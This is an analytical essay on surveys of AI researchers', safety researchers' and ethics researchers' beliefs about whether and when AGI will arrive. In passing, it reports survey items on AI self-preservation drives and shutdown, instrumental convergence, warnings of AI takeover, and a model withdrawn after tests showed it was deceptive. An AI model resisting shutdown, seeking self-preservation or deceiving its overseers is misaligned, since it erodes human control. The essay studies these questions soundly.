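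There is slight evidence that respondents understood the terms differently. RTInsights reports that 84% considered neural networks alone insufficient for AGI, which is more than the 76% who doubted scaling. The 84% figure should be the lower one, because doubting neural networks means ruling out even those nobody has invented yet, while doubting scaling means ruling out only bigger versions of what exists. Some respondents may have counted symbolic tools among current approaches, and so thought that scaling the two together might work. Or different people may have answered the two questions, since respondents chose their own topics.

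If a company builds a system in 2032 that everyone accepts as AGI, it might have a much larger language model at its core, be trained by trial and error on tasks that take weeks, and use a proof checker for its logic. A respondent who said in 2025 that scaling was likely to produce AGI could reasonably point to the larger model, while one who said it was very unlikely could reasonably point to the training method and the proof checker.

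### Critics of scaling who have another method in mind

In the AFP article in Fortune, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said that "just scaling up LLMs" (large language models) would not lead to human-level AI. The word "just" leaves open the possibility that language models could contribute to it.

Other critics are more explicit about what they would do instead. In *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, Belle and Marcus argue against the idea that "scaling is all you need" and favour systems that combine neural networks with symbolic reasoning. Scientific American describes a surge of papers on such combinations since about 2021 and reports hopes that a better combination could lead to AGI. Critics sometimes object to scaling because they are optimistic about AGI and do not want most of the money spent on a method they think will fail.

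Francesca Rossi, who led the AAAI study as the society's president, is harder to classify. Brodsky's *Beyond big models* presents Rossi as believing that if anyone ever achieves AGI, it will take structured reasoning as well as deep learning. (Rossi works at IBM, which published the interview and has a research project on combining the two, so some enthusiasm for the combination is to be expected.) Rossi also points out that people mean different things by AGI, and would rather have AI that augments human intelligence than AI that replaces it. So Rossi doubts that deep learning alone is enough, but gives no clear opinion on whether AGI is possible and shows some distaste for the goal. A survey that asked only about scaling would record Rossi and Marcus as agreeing.

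Doubt about scaling does have some bearing on dates. Let *s* be the chance that scaling produces AGI by a certain year, and *m* the chance that, if scaling fails, some other method produces it by then. The total chance of AGI by that year is

*s* + (1 − *s*) × *m*

Ines, the invented researcher who tests hiring software, gave 2055 as her date for AGI while doubting that bigger language models would lead there. Her answers are consistent if she gives scaling a 10% chance of producing AGI by 2055 and other methods a 45% chance if scaling fails, for a total of 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.45, or about 50%. A colleague who also gives scaling 10%, but gives other methods only 5%, ends up at about 15%. Both would have answered "unlikely" to AAAI and been counted in the 76%, even though Ines thinks AGI by 2055 is more than three times as likely as her colleague does.

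Most of the difference between them comes from *m*, which AAAI's question about scaling didn't cover. This may explain how 76% of respondents could doubt scaling in AAAI's survey while 51% called AGI inevitable in a University College London survey. It also means that someone who stops believing that scaling will produce AGI should push back their expected date only as far as they think the alternatives are slow. That could be decades for someone who expected scaling to produce AGI by 2030, but very little for someone who never expected much from scaling.

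### Two measurements from 2022

Researchers were already combining doubt about scaling with belief in progress before ChatGPT came out. In May and June 2022, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) surveyed researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle human language. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* reports the answers of 327 researchers who had each published at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years, about 5% of those eligible. Americans were overrepresented, and the organisers suspected that Twitter users were too.

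Of those who took a side, 57% agreed that recent large-scale models were significant steps toward AGI. Only 17% agreed that scaled-up versions of established techniques would be enough to solve practically any important problem in NLP, even with all the computing power and data that could exist this century. Since 57 minus 17 is 40, roughly 40% or more must have thought that large models were a real step toward AGI and also that scaling wouldn't be enough, even for language. (The figure is rough because each percentage leaves out the people who took no side on that statement.)

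The statement about scaling didn't mention AGI, but the share of respondents who agreed with it gives a rough upper limit on the share who expected scaling to produce AGI. An AI that matched people at most cognitive tasks could presumably handle the important problems in NLP, so anyone who expected scaling to produce one should have agreed. Few respondents agreed, though on average they predicted that 47% of their colleagues would, which was the largest error in the survey.

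Michael and colleagues deliberately left AGI undefined and told respondents to use whatever definition they thought the field should adopt, which makes the 57% hard to compare with other figures. But respondents could reject a question as ill-posed, so those who find the term AGI empty didn't have to express that by disagreeing. Opt-outs of all kinds made up less than a fifth of the responses to every question.

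A set of interviews from February and March 2022 came closer to separating the question of whether AGI will ever exist from the question of how it might be built. The interviewer spoke to 97 machine-learning researchers, 92 of them selected from submissions to the NeurIPS and ICML conferences. The interviewer described an AI with the cognitive abilities to replace all current human jobs, including those of scientists and chief executives, and said that continued scaling might produce it or that the field might need a new paradigm. The researchers were then asked whether such an AI would ever exist, by any method.

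Of the 97 people interviewed, 73 (75%) said at some point that AGI would be built. Thirty said it wouldn't, and several people said both. Those who said it would be built did not all expect it soon. Of the 73, 32% gave a date within 50 years and 40% gave one between 50 and 200 years away, with some people giving more than one answer. These numbers are fairly rough. The question followed a speech about how fast AI had been improving, which may have encouraged people to say yes, and one person did most of the sorting of free-flowing conversations into categories.

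The people who said AGI would never be built most often explained that they couldn't see it coming out of current progress in AI. The interviewer had just invited them to imagine a change of paradigm, but they still judged the goal by the methods they knew. This argument is weak because it rules out only known methods, though it is a natural one to make, since nobody can picture a method that nobody has invented. Some of AAAI's 76% probably reason the same way, so for them doubting scaling does mean doubting AGI, but we can't tell from the survey how many of them there are.

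## What do AI-safety researchers believe about AGI?

AI-safety researchers seem to assume that AGI is possible, and most of them expect it much sooner than AI researchers in general do. In a February 2026 survey of 59 AI-safety leaders, the median year for a 50% chance of AGI was 2033. They agree less on whether current methods will achieve it. Stuart Russell, one of the community's best-known members, thinks they won't, but still considers the danger urgent. The samples are small, though, and people who expect AGI soon have more reason than others to take up safety work.

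### One survey that separates the groups

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed safety researchers, other academics and people in industry on the same statements. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at the NeurIPS conference, and 111 (about 10%) responded. The answers probably date from the second half of 2024, since Field ran the survey during a summer fellowship and gave some respondents an essay published in June 2024.

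Field defined AGI as AI that is "better at STEM research than the best human scientists", whatever else it can do. This sets a very high bar for science and none at all for physical work. Respondents rated nine statements on an agreement scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), with 3 as neutral. The average ratings were:

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
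| Existing machine-learning paradigms can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
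| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Some AIs may have a welfare we should care about | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

Safety researchers were the only group that leaned towards thinking existing methods can produce AGI, but their score of 3.57 was only about halfway between neutral and agreement. Across the whole sample, 27% agreed, roughly in line with the AAAI result on scaling. People in industry were slightly more doubtful than academics.

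The statement that AGI is "too far away to be worth worrying about" combines a claim about timing with a judgement about priorities. A researcher who expects AGI in 2080, and thinks it will take fifty years to learn how to control it, would disagree as strongly as one who expects it in 2027. The low score of 1.86 therefore shows that safety researchers think AGI is worth worrying about, as expected given their job, but it is weak evidence of when they expect AGI.

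In this sample, safety researchers and academics disagreed most about whether the risks are overstated (a gap of 1.70 points) and whether people can always turn off a misbehaving AI (1.64). They disagreed less about whether existing paradigms would produce advanced AI (1.17).

### What seven people can show

Very likely only seven safety researchers rated the statements, though this number is inferred from their average ratings and Field does not give it. Field reports that 9.3% of respondents were safety researchers. That would be ten people out of 111, but many respondents dropped out along the way, and the percentages for the different careers fit a total of 86 answers, eight of them from safety researchers. Each rating is a whole number, so an average of seven ratings must be a whole number of sevenths. The safety group's 1.86 is 13/7, its 3.57 is 25/7, and its other seven averages are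 also whole numbers of sevenths. No other group of ten or fewer people could produce an average of 1.86. The same reasoning suggests that 55 academics and 14 people from industry rated the statements.

The group has only seven people, so one answer can change its average a lot. If one of them had answered 1 instead of 5 about existing paradigms, the average would have dropped by 0.57, half the gap with the academics.

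A standard calculation shows how far chance could have moved the gap. Ratings of this statement had a standard deviation (a measure of how widely answers spread around the average) of 1.18 across the whole sample. If the spread was about the same in both groups, the standard error of the difference between them is

1.18 × √(1/7 + 1/55) ≈ 0.47

The observed gap is 1.17, with a 95% interval (about two standard errors either side) of roughly 0.2 to 2.1. A gap of 0.2 would be barely noticeable, while 2.1 would separate people who mostly disagree from people who mostly agree. For the statement about AGI being too far away, the interval is 0.3 to 2.4. The difference between the groups is probably real, but Field's data can't show how large it is.

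Even these intervals are too narrow, because they assume the seven were a random sample of safety researchers. Most of the survey's safety researchers came from the Cambridge ERA:AI Fellowship, which also funded the survey. People who chose the same fellowship and spent a summer in the same discussions are likely to resemble each other more than they resemble the rest of the field.

### AI as a tool and AI as an agent

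Field's main conclusion is that experts hold one of two world views. The first is that AI is a controllable tool. People who think future AIs will have no goals of their own also tend to think that the risks are overstated and that someone can always switch a bad system off. The second is that AI is an uncontrollable agent, more like a new species than a piece of software. People who expect advanced AIs to develop a drive to preserve themselves also tend to think technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. Safety researchers were more likely to hold the second view.

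"Two world views" may be too strong a description, because many respondents could have held a bit of both. Field grouped statements rather than people, linking two statements if their correlation was at least 0.25. At a correlation of 0.25, answers to one statement account for only about 6% of the variation in answers to the other. The average ratings of the "tool" statements were also close to neutral.

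Field doesn't list the statement about existing paradigms among those with the strongest correlations. Someone who thinks current methods will produce AGI could apparently expect either an obedient tool or an agent with its own plans.

Field also asked when we should build AGI and offered four choices: "never", "eventually, but not soon", "soon, but not as fast as possible", and "as fast as possible". Most safety researchers chose "eventually, but not soon". People in industry were more divided, and about 36% of them (five people, if there were fourteen) wanted rapid development.

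Answering "never" here suggests a belief that AGI is possible, because nobody needs to forbid something that can't happen. People who gave that answer also rated the idea that we can always turn AIs off at only 1.8 on average, compared with 3.4 among those who wanted AGI soon, so they seem to have been picturing a powerful system. The question had no answer option for people who think AGI can't be built. One respondent commented that neural techniques could never produce it, but that again rules out a method and not AGI itself.

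### When safety researchers expect AGI

Field didn't ask for dates. AE Studio, a company that does some research on AI alignment, came closer in early 2024, when it surveyed about 125 alignment researchers. As AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports, most of them did not expect AGI within five years, which would have meant by early 2029. They did, however, think that most other alignment researchers expected it by then. Safety researchers had apparently come to believe the popular story about their own field. (NLP researchers misjudged their colleagues' faith in scaling in much the same way.)

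AE Studio recruited its respondents through posts on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. Most were under 30, though 18% helped to lead an alignment organisation. Respondents who did not expect AGI within five years may still have expected it soon afterwards or decades later. The respondents were still concerned about AI, since more than 60% of them supported pausing its development or slowing it dramatically.

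*Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* reports answers collected in February 2026 from 59 people invited to the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the field. The median year for a 50% chance of AGI was 2033, and the middle half of answers ran from 2031 to 2036. For a 25% chance, the median was 2030. Of the respondents, 22% thought AGI was at least as likely as not to arrive by 2030, and 73% thought it was at least as likely as not to arrive by 2035. The earliest answer was 2027 and the latest 2045.

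The organisers defined AGI as AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy, better and more cheaply than human workers. They asked about feasibility, not adoption. The definition includes physical jobs, and several respondents said they would have given earlier dates for office work alone. One said the difference would be one to three years.

That wording is close to AI Impacts' question about the full automation of labour, for which AI researchers in general gave a 50% date of 2116. The safety leaders' date is 83 years earlier, but much of that gap must come from differences in when and what each group was asked. AI Impacts asked in 2023, more than two years before the summit. It also asked about every occupation, after questions that probably pushed the date back, whereas the summit's definition leaves out the hardest tenth of jobs. Still, these differences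 are unlikely to explain the whole gap. In 2023 at least 15% of AI researchers gave human-level AI no more than a 10% chance by 2063, while nobody at the summit gave a 50% date later than 2045.

Commenters on the survey argued about whom it represents. One complained that the organisers had chosen attendees partly for holding views associated with effective altruism, which the commenter estimated make up perhaps 30% of thinking about AI safety and existential risk. Another listed five groups within the field, including academic machine-learning researchers and campaigners for a pause, and an attendee replied that about half of them were decently represented. It isn't clear that a broader guest list would have produced later dates, since the academics might have given later ones but the campaigners probably wouldn't have.

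A third commenter raised the more basic problem that believing in AGI makes someone more likely to be in the sample, which makes the sample's belief in AGI less impressive. People who think AGI is a long way off are less likely to become AI-safety leaders, and people who worry about AI's present harms without expecting AGI soon tend to call themselves AI ethicists and stay away from such summits.

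Each person may also be less certain than the close agreement on dates in the 2030s suggests. Another commenter pointed to the January 2026 forecasts of Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. Kokotajlo gave superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, a 10% chance of arriving by 2027 and a 10% chance of arriving after 2195. Lifland's equivalent dates were 2028 and 2165. Each of these ranges covers more than a century, while the 50% dates of all 59 leaders fall within 18 years. Although Kokotajlo and Lifland are among the people most closely associated with short timelines, both gave at least a 10% chance that superintelligence would not come this century.

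### Have people with short timelines been right so far?

The forecasters in a survey run by the website AI Digest resemble the safety community in some ways. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies AI trends, analysed the answers of 421 people who predicted around the start of 2025 how far AI would advance by the end of the year. Half expected HLMI (machines better and cheaper than people at every task) by 2030, and 90% expected it by 2040. Three-quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that HLMI would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

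Epoch AI considers these beliefs fairly common among safety researchers, but the forecasters were not a sample of them. AI Digest recruited mainly through its newsletter and posts on X, and 27% of the forecasters had no professional or academic experience in AI. Their HLMI dates are at best a rough guide to what the safety community believes. Their forecasts for 2025 are more useful, because anyone can check them:

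| Measure | When the survey opened | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems (human expert = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing software bugs | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
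| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The forecasters expected very fast progress on the tests and were mostly right, though an early result helped some of them. OpenAI's o3 model raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24% around the time the survey began, so a forecast of 40% is less remarkable than it looks. Their largest errors about AI's abilities and revenue were underestimates. They gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the danger that its models could help create chemical, biological or nuclear threats, which it did. Revenue was almost double their forecast. They overestimated how much the public would worry.

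This doesn't show that they are right about HLMI. The people who expected HLMI by 2030 forecast 2025 about as well as those who expected it later, who had a slight advantage that could easily be chance. Forecasting 2025 well was therefore not a sign of having the right long-term date. Epoch AI suggests a reason. Lifland, whose median date for AGI was around 2031, and Ege Erdil, co-founder of the company Mechanize, who has argued that AGI is several decades away, could expect similar test scores next year but disagree about how much those scores reveal about the distance to AGI. Another year of scores won't settle that disagreement. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that no expert has a track record of predicting AGI, because AGI hasn't arrived yet.

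Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, offers better evidence against the charge that people with short timelines have simply been fooled by hype. Todd compared several groups' forecasts with about 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have unusually good records in forecasting tournaments, were among those who underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Todd has a stake in the answer, having argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, although Todd's own forecasts also underestimated progress.

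### The range of views within the community

The earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slowed development. They define its arrival as roughly the point when a company would rather have AI researchers alone than the world's best human researchers without AI. This is narrower than AGI, since a system could run a laboratory's research and still be unable to look after a patient. The forecasters think the remaining steps could follow quickly because AI would then be improving AI, but that is a separate claim.

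Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, is about as alarmed. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, Christiano said that AI systems could take over within six to twelve months, and called for a pause until alignment and security are in much better shape. This is a weaker claim than a prediction that they will take over, though people often repeat such warnings as if they were predictions.

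The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is among the most pessimistic organisations about what superhuman AI would do, but it is vague about when such AI will arrive. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) says its staff are "uncomfortable ruling out" AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and would be "moderately surprised" if it were still two decades away. MIRI confidently predicts an unprecedented catastrophe if such AI arrives this decade, a view that someone who expects AGI in 2044 could also hold.

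In *‘We could hit a wall’* (2026), Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who now works on safety, also says that progress could stall, though he thinks this is unlikely. He warns that a stall could cause a financial crash, because so many investors are counting on the present pace.

Russell fits the reputation least well. In February 2026 he said he had "never really bought into this scaling argument" and predicted that the investment bubble would burst without major breakthroughs (*AI pioneer Stuart Russell warns of $3 trillion AI bubble*). He had already said in 2025 that the benefits of conventional scaling had visibly levelled off (Landymore, *Majority of AI Researchers Say Tech Industry Is Pouring Billions*). His doubts about current methods are hard to distinguish from those of a critic in the AI-ethics community.

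Russell's technical objection is that the field trains circuits when it should be building systems that learn programs. A neural network, like a circuit, has a fixed set of connections, and training adjusts their strengths. A program can repeat a step as often as necessary. A few lines of code can add two numbers of any length, whereas a fixed circuit built for ten-digit numbers can't add eleven-digit ones. Russell thinks this is why AI needs so much data. According to Stellar Moments' *Stuart Russell* (2026), a summary of a podcast interview, he said that a person may learn from four or five examples what today's systems learn from four or five billion.

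The objection applies less neatly to reasoning models. They run the same network repeatedly as they work through a problem, and they can write and use programs, so the whole system can do things that a single pass can't. Russell says that scaling up reasoning models won't be enough either. But his talk of levelling off already looks dated. According to Lifland and colleagues, the AI-testing organisation METR had estimated by November 2026 that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Russell could still be right that AGI needs several breakthroughs, but if AI is speeding up research, they may not take long.

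Russell is still worried. In the same month as his remarks about scaling, he said that "whoever gets AGI first, everyone loses", because nobody knows how to control systems more intelligent than people. *Big Tech execs playing 'Russian roulette' in the AI arms race* (Bove, 2026) reports that he also accused technology executives of playing Russian roulette. After OpenAI scrapped a model that tests had shown to be deceptive, he said "I think it's about time", according to The Information's October 2026 article *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*.

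Russell's position is consistent, because urgency depends on how long the problem will take to solve as well as on how soon AGI will arrive. If people need thirty years to learn to control AGI, and there is a one-in-five chance that it will arrive within twenty, they should start now, even though AGI will probably arrive later than that. He also thinks breakthroughs are unpredictable, so someone who believes AGI depends on them can't safely assume that it is far off.

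### Do short timelines lead people into safety work?

Safety researchers could expect AGI sooner than others because people who expect it soon go into safety, or because working in safety changes their minds. The first explanation could produce a large gap even if nobody changed their mind. Suppose that 200 out of 1,000 AI researchers expect AGI within ten years, and that 5% of them move into safety, compared with 1% of the other 800. The safety group then has ten people who expect AGI within ten years and eight who don't. That is more than half of the group, compared with a fifth of the original 1,000.

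Field favours a version of the second explanation for beliefs about risk, suggesting that many sceptics don't know the safety literature. Respondents who were more familiar with "instrumental convergence", the idea that AIs with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as staying switched on, were less likely to call the risks overstated. But the correlation was only −0.23, and the causation could run the other way, since people who aren't worried have little reason to read about the subject. Field also overstates the ignorance. He writes in the abstract that only 21% of experts had heard of instrumental convergence, but 21% is the share who knew it at least fairly well, and another 16% or so knew a little about it.

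Field tested whether a short reading would change respondents' views. Respondents rated the nine statements, read one of four passages chosen at random, and rated the statements again. Three of the passages warned about advanced technology, including one by Russell, and the fourth was a magazine article about AI that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. Concern rose slightly after the reading, but not by enough to rule out chance. This is evidence only against the idea that sceptics would change their minds if they heard the basic argument, because reading a passage for less than five minutes is very different from spending years among colleagues who talk about AGI every day.

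AE Studio's results hint that pressure to conform wasn't driving alignment researchers' AGI forecasts. In early 2024, most of them thought their colleagues expected AGI within five years, but didn't expect it that soon themselves. If joining the community made people adopt what they thought the group believed, they should have given earlier dates.

Russell's own history fits neither explanation well. In Bomke's (2026) interview with him, *It's time to get rid of the CEO*, he recalls that his 1994 textbook already ended with a chapter called "What if we succeed?", though at the time he thought dangerous AI was a very long way off. He changed direction during a sabbatical in Paris between 2012 and 2014. He saw no roadmap to AGI then, but he saw that one might emerge, and that possibility, even without a date, was enough to make him start working on how to control AGI.

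It's also possible that following AI closely both shortens people's timelines and makes them worry, without either belief causing the other. Surveys taken only once, after people have joined, can't distinguish between these explanations. A fellowship such as ERA could learn more by asking all applicants when they expect AGI, then asking them again a year later, including those it turned down.

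## What do AI-ethics researchers believe about AGI?

No published survey seems to have asked AI-ethics researchers, as a group, whether or when anyone can build AGI, so the best available evidence is what they write. The best-known writers mostly don't call AGI impossible. They call the term too vague to guide research, object to building a system with no defined purpose, doubt that large language models will lead to AGI, or complain that the subject draws attention away from present harms. The boldest claims of impossibility come from outside the ethics conferences, and the most rigorous of them depends on a proof with a serious gap.

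### A community nobody has surveyed

AI Impacts left FAccT and AIES off the list of venues for its 2023 survey, although Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face told Scientific American that these are the top venues for AI and ethics. Some ethics researchers must have received invitations anyway, because they also publish at conferences such as NeurIPS. Mitchell received one. But the published results don't show which answers came from ethics researchers.

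Field's survey comes closest to comparing communities, but it had no separate category for ethics researchers. Any who took part are probably among the academics or the people in industry. Across the whole sample, 42% agreed that AGI is "too far away to be worth worrying about". Someone who finds the term "AGI" meaningless might agree because she doesn't worry about AGI, and her answer would wrongly suggest that she expects it to be far off. She might also leave the survey unfinished and not be counted in the results.

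Mitchell said she ignored her invitation because she generally doesn't answer emails from strangers who want her to do more work. She suspected that busy people skip such surveys, while junior researchers and people keen to be heard reply. She was right that much-cited authors reply less. Thomas Dietterich, who declined after reading the questions, is a better example of someone who didn't take part because of them.

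Refusals like his can distort a result badly. Suppose someone asks 1,000 ethics researchers when they expect AGI, and their willingness to reply depends on what they think of it:

| View of AGI | Invited | Share who reply | Replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| The term is meaningless | 300 | 5% | 15 |
| It will come after 2100, or never | 300 | 10% | 30 |
| It will come by 2100 | 400 | 20% | 80 |

In this invented community, 40% of people expect AGI this century, but 64% of those who reply to the survey do (80 out of 125). If the organisers then discard the 15 replies saying that the question makes no sense, the figure rises to 73%. The overall response rate would be 12.5%, close to the 15% that AI Impacts achieved, and a reader could not tell from it that the survey overstates how many people expect AGI.

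Enthusiasts can produce the same distortion by being more willing to respond. Before the AI Impacts surveys, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran one with 170 respondents. According to *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017), 72 of them had attended a conference on AGI, and that group was the most willing to take part. Only 29 of the 170 were among the 100 most-cited authors in AI.

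The bias could also run the other way. If a well-known critic of AGI hype sent a survey to everyone at FAccT, the people most eager to respond might be those who wanted to denounce the idea of AGI. Without information about the people who didn't respond, nobody can tell how biased a survey of this community would be, or in which direction.

### AGI as a badly defined goal

Mitchell and fifteen co-authors argue in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul et al., 2025) that a field shouldn't organise itself around a term whose users disagree about what it means. Two of the other co-authors work at Google, which is trying to build AGI.

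The word "general" is a large part of why AGI is hard to define. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues list eight meanings it has in machine learning, including the variety of tasks a system can do, whether it can learn any task at all, how well it handles data unlike its training data, and whether its performance surprises people. A system that handles a thousand familiar tasks but fails at every new one is general in the first sense but not the third. "Intelligence" is no easier to define, since psychologists have studied it for generations without agreeing on what it is.

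Vague goals also make for bad science. If a laboratory announces a step towards AGI, a sceptic can't show that it is wrong, because almost any improvement is a step towards AGI under somebody's definition. Johnson argues that a benchmark helps to shape what a model appears to be, so a test for AGI wouldn't simply detect something that was already there. A better definition might not solve this problem.

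Still, vagueness alone is a weak objection. Ethics researchers study fairness even though it has several incompatible mathematical definitions. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues accept this, and think open disagreement about fairness or privacy is healthy. They object to how people use "AGI", because they think the term's popularity creates an illusion of agreement. A careful writer can answer much of this objection by defining the term, as Field and AI Impacts both did.

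These sixteen researchers don't say whether they think AGI is possible. They argue against the suggestion that better definitions could rescue AGI as a goal, but they "cannot rule out the possibility" that someone will find a definition that does. They add that they don't know every conception of AGI well enough to reach definitive conclusions. They would like the field to have many specific goals or, if it must have a single one, to aim at supporting and benefiting human beings. Someone could agree with all of this and still expect machines to do most office work by 2035.

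Others are harsher about the concept. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues quote one critic, Mueller, who calls AGI "a meaningless concept, an emperor with no clothes". If the concept is meaningless, then so are the claims that AGI is impossible and that it is near, and a critic can't consistently claim either. The popular view that ethics researchers deny AGI can exist leaves out this position.

### Objections to building it

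Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who works on algorithmic bias, and the philosopher Émile P. Torres wrote what is probably the best-known attack on AGI from the ethics side. In the abstract of their 2024 paper, reprinted by the Center for Genetics and Society, they complain that researchers pursue AGI without seriously asking whether it "can and should be built". They raise the question of feasibility here, but they mainly argue about whether AGI should be built.

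The first argument comes from engineering. Engineers test a product under the conditions in which people will use it. A bridge has a maximum load, and a system that transcribes phone calls to a clinic has a list of languages and an acceptable error rate. A system that is supposed to do anything, anywhere, has no such conditions, so nobody can design a test that shows which uses are safe. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Jaiswal's (2025) summary of the paper, quotes Gebru and Torres as recommending "well-defined, well-scoped systems" instead.

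Gebru and Torres intend this argument to apply to today's chatbots too. They say that the quest for AGI has already produced systems that are "unscoped and thus unsafe". They also blame it for heavy environmental damage, for datasets too large for anyone to document properly, and for letting companies present themselves as guardians of humanity while they release unsafe products. These harms come from trying to build AGI, whether or not anyone succeeds, so someone who is sure that AGI is impossible and someone who expects it in five years could both accept the argument.

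One could reply that ordinary computers are also general-purpose, and people deal with that by testing each application separately. This would work for AI only if companies restricted their systems to the applications they had tested, which is close to what Gebru and Torres want.

Gebru and Torres's second argument is historical. On *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a web page of DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, they trace the goal of AGI back to the Anglo-American eugenics of the twentieth century, and say that the eugenicists' discriminatory attitudes survive in the movement to build AGI. TESCREAL stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, overlapping movements whose members, they say, have done much to drive the pursuit of AGI. Transhumanists want to use technology to enhance human beings radically, and longtermists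 give great weight to the vast number of people who might live in the far future.

Torres spent years in the longtermist movement before turning against it. In a 2023 public conversation with Gebru, Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Torres said that people who want to speed up AI and people who fear it mostly share one vision of the future, in which humans become digital and colonise space. The two groups differ mainly over how likely AGI is to kill everyone first. Gebru called this way of thinking a secular religion.

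Even if this history is accurate, it explains why some people want AGI but doesn't show whether it can be built, since people can pursue a feasible goal for bad reasons. The history does give outsiders some reason to discount believers' confidence, because the idea of living in the generation that decides humanity's fate is attractive regardless of the evidence. But the AI Impacts surveys show that many researchers outside these movements also expect human-level AI, and the argument hardly applies to them.

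### AGI as a distraction

Gebru also has a more practical reason for her irritation with the subject. She told Truthdig that people who talked about AGI saving or destroying humanity had been on the fringe a decade earlier, when she could avoid them. By 2023, she said, they had so much influence over AI funding that she felt they were preventing her from doing her job. She also said that when CNN asked Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning who now warns about AI, about her concerns over language models, he called them minuscule compared with his own.

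The AI Now Institute similarly complains that in politics AGI has become "the argument to end all other arguments", because people can justify any sacrifice for a technology that will supposedly solve everything. Its example is Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who argued that people aren't organised to solve climate change anyway, so building more data centres for AI is the better bet. The institute also recalls a Reagan administration programme in the 1980s that spent a billion dollars on general advances in AI, largely through more computing power and data, and failed to meet its own goals.

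AGI could be a distraction even if it can be built, just as a real asteroid due in a century could distract a government from a flood this week. AI Now itself warns that power would become still more concentrated "if AGI ever were achieved". The "ever" is sceptical, but the warning suggests that AI Now doesn't rule AGI out, since people don't usually worry about who would control something they think cannot exist.

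Elsewhere AI Now comes closer to denying that AGI is feasible. It cites the linguist Emily Bender and the political scientist Henry Farrell for what it calls a more fundamental debunking, and quotes Farrell's remark that large models can never be intelligent in the way that humans, or even bumblebees, are. AI Now's reason is that AI cannot create and can only reflect, compress or remix what people have already made. Farrell's remark is about large models, but this reason is about AI in general, and AI Now gives no argument connecting the two. The remark is also about how a machine is intelligent, while most definitions of AGI concern only what the machine can do. AI systems have since proved mathematical conjectures that people had failed to prove for decades, which is evidence against the claim that AI can't create.

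AI Now objects to separating doubts about current methods from doubts about AGI. It says that when someone points out a flaw in language models, believers reply that AGI will be a wholly new paradigm without that flaw. No weakness in any existing system can then count against AGI. This is a fair criticism of a company that raises money on the strength of its current models and then appeals to unknown future ones when those models disappoint. But the claim that someone will eventually find a way to build AGI could still be true, even though it is hard to refute and may be useless to an investor.

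The same applies to AI Now's use of the AAAI result on scaling, which it quotes against companies that promise AGI within about two years. The result is a reasonable argument against that timeline, since a method nobody has invented yet would be unlikely to deliver AGI so quickly, but it would be a poor argument against AGI in 2060.

Other critics argue that the question matters little. Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, in their 2025 book The AI Con, treat "AI" as a marketing term, which leaves little room for debate about when AGI will arrive. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan take a milder position. They titled one 2025 essay AGI Is Not a Milestone, and in another, AI as Normal Technology, they compare AI with electricity and the internet, whose large effects took decades. On that view, the date AGI arrives is not very important, even if machines can eventually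 match people.

### The argument that AGI is intractable

The most serious argument against feasibility comes from cognitive science. In *Reclaiming AI as a theoretical tool for cognitive science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues accept that human thought may be a form of computation, but deny that this makes it practical to build a machine that thinks like a human. They say they have proved that the task is "intrinsically computationally intractable", and conclude that any system built in the short run is at best a decoy.

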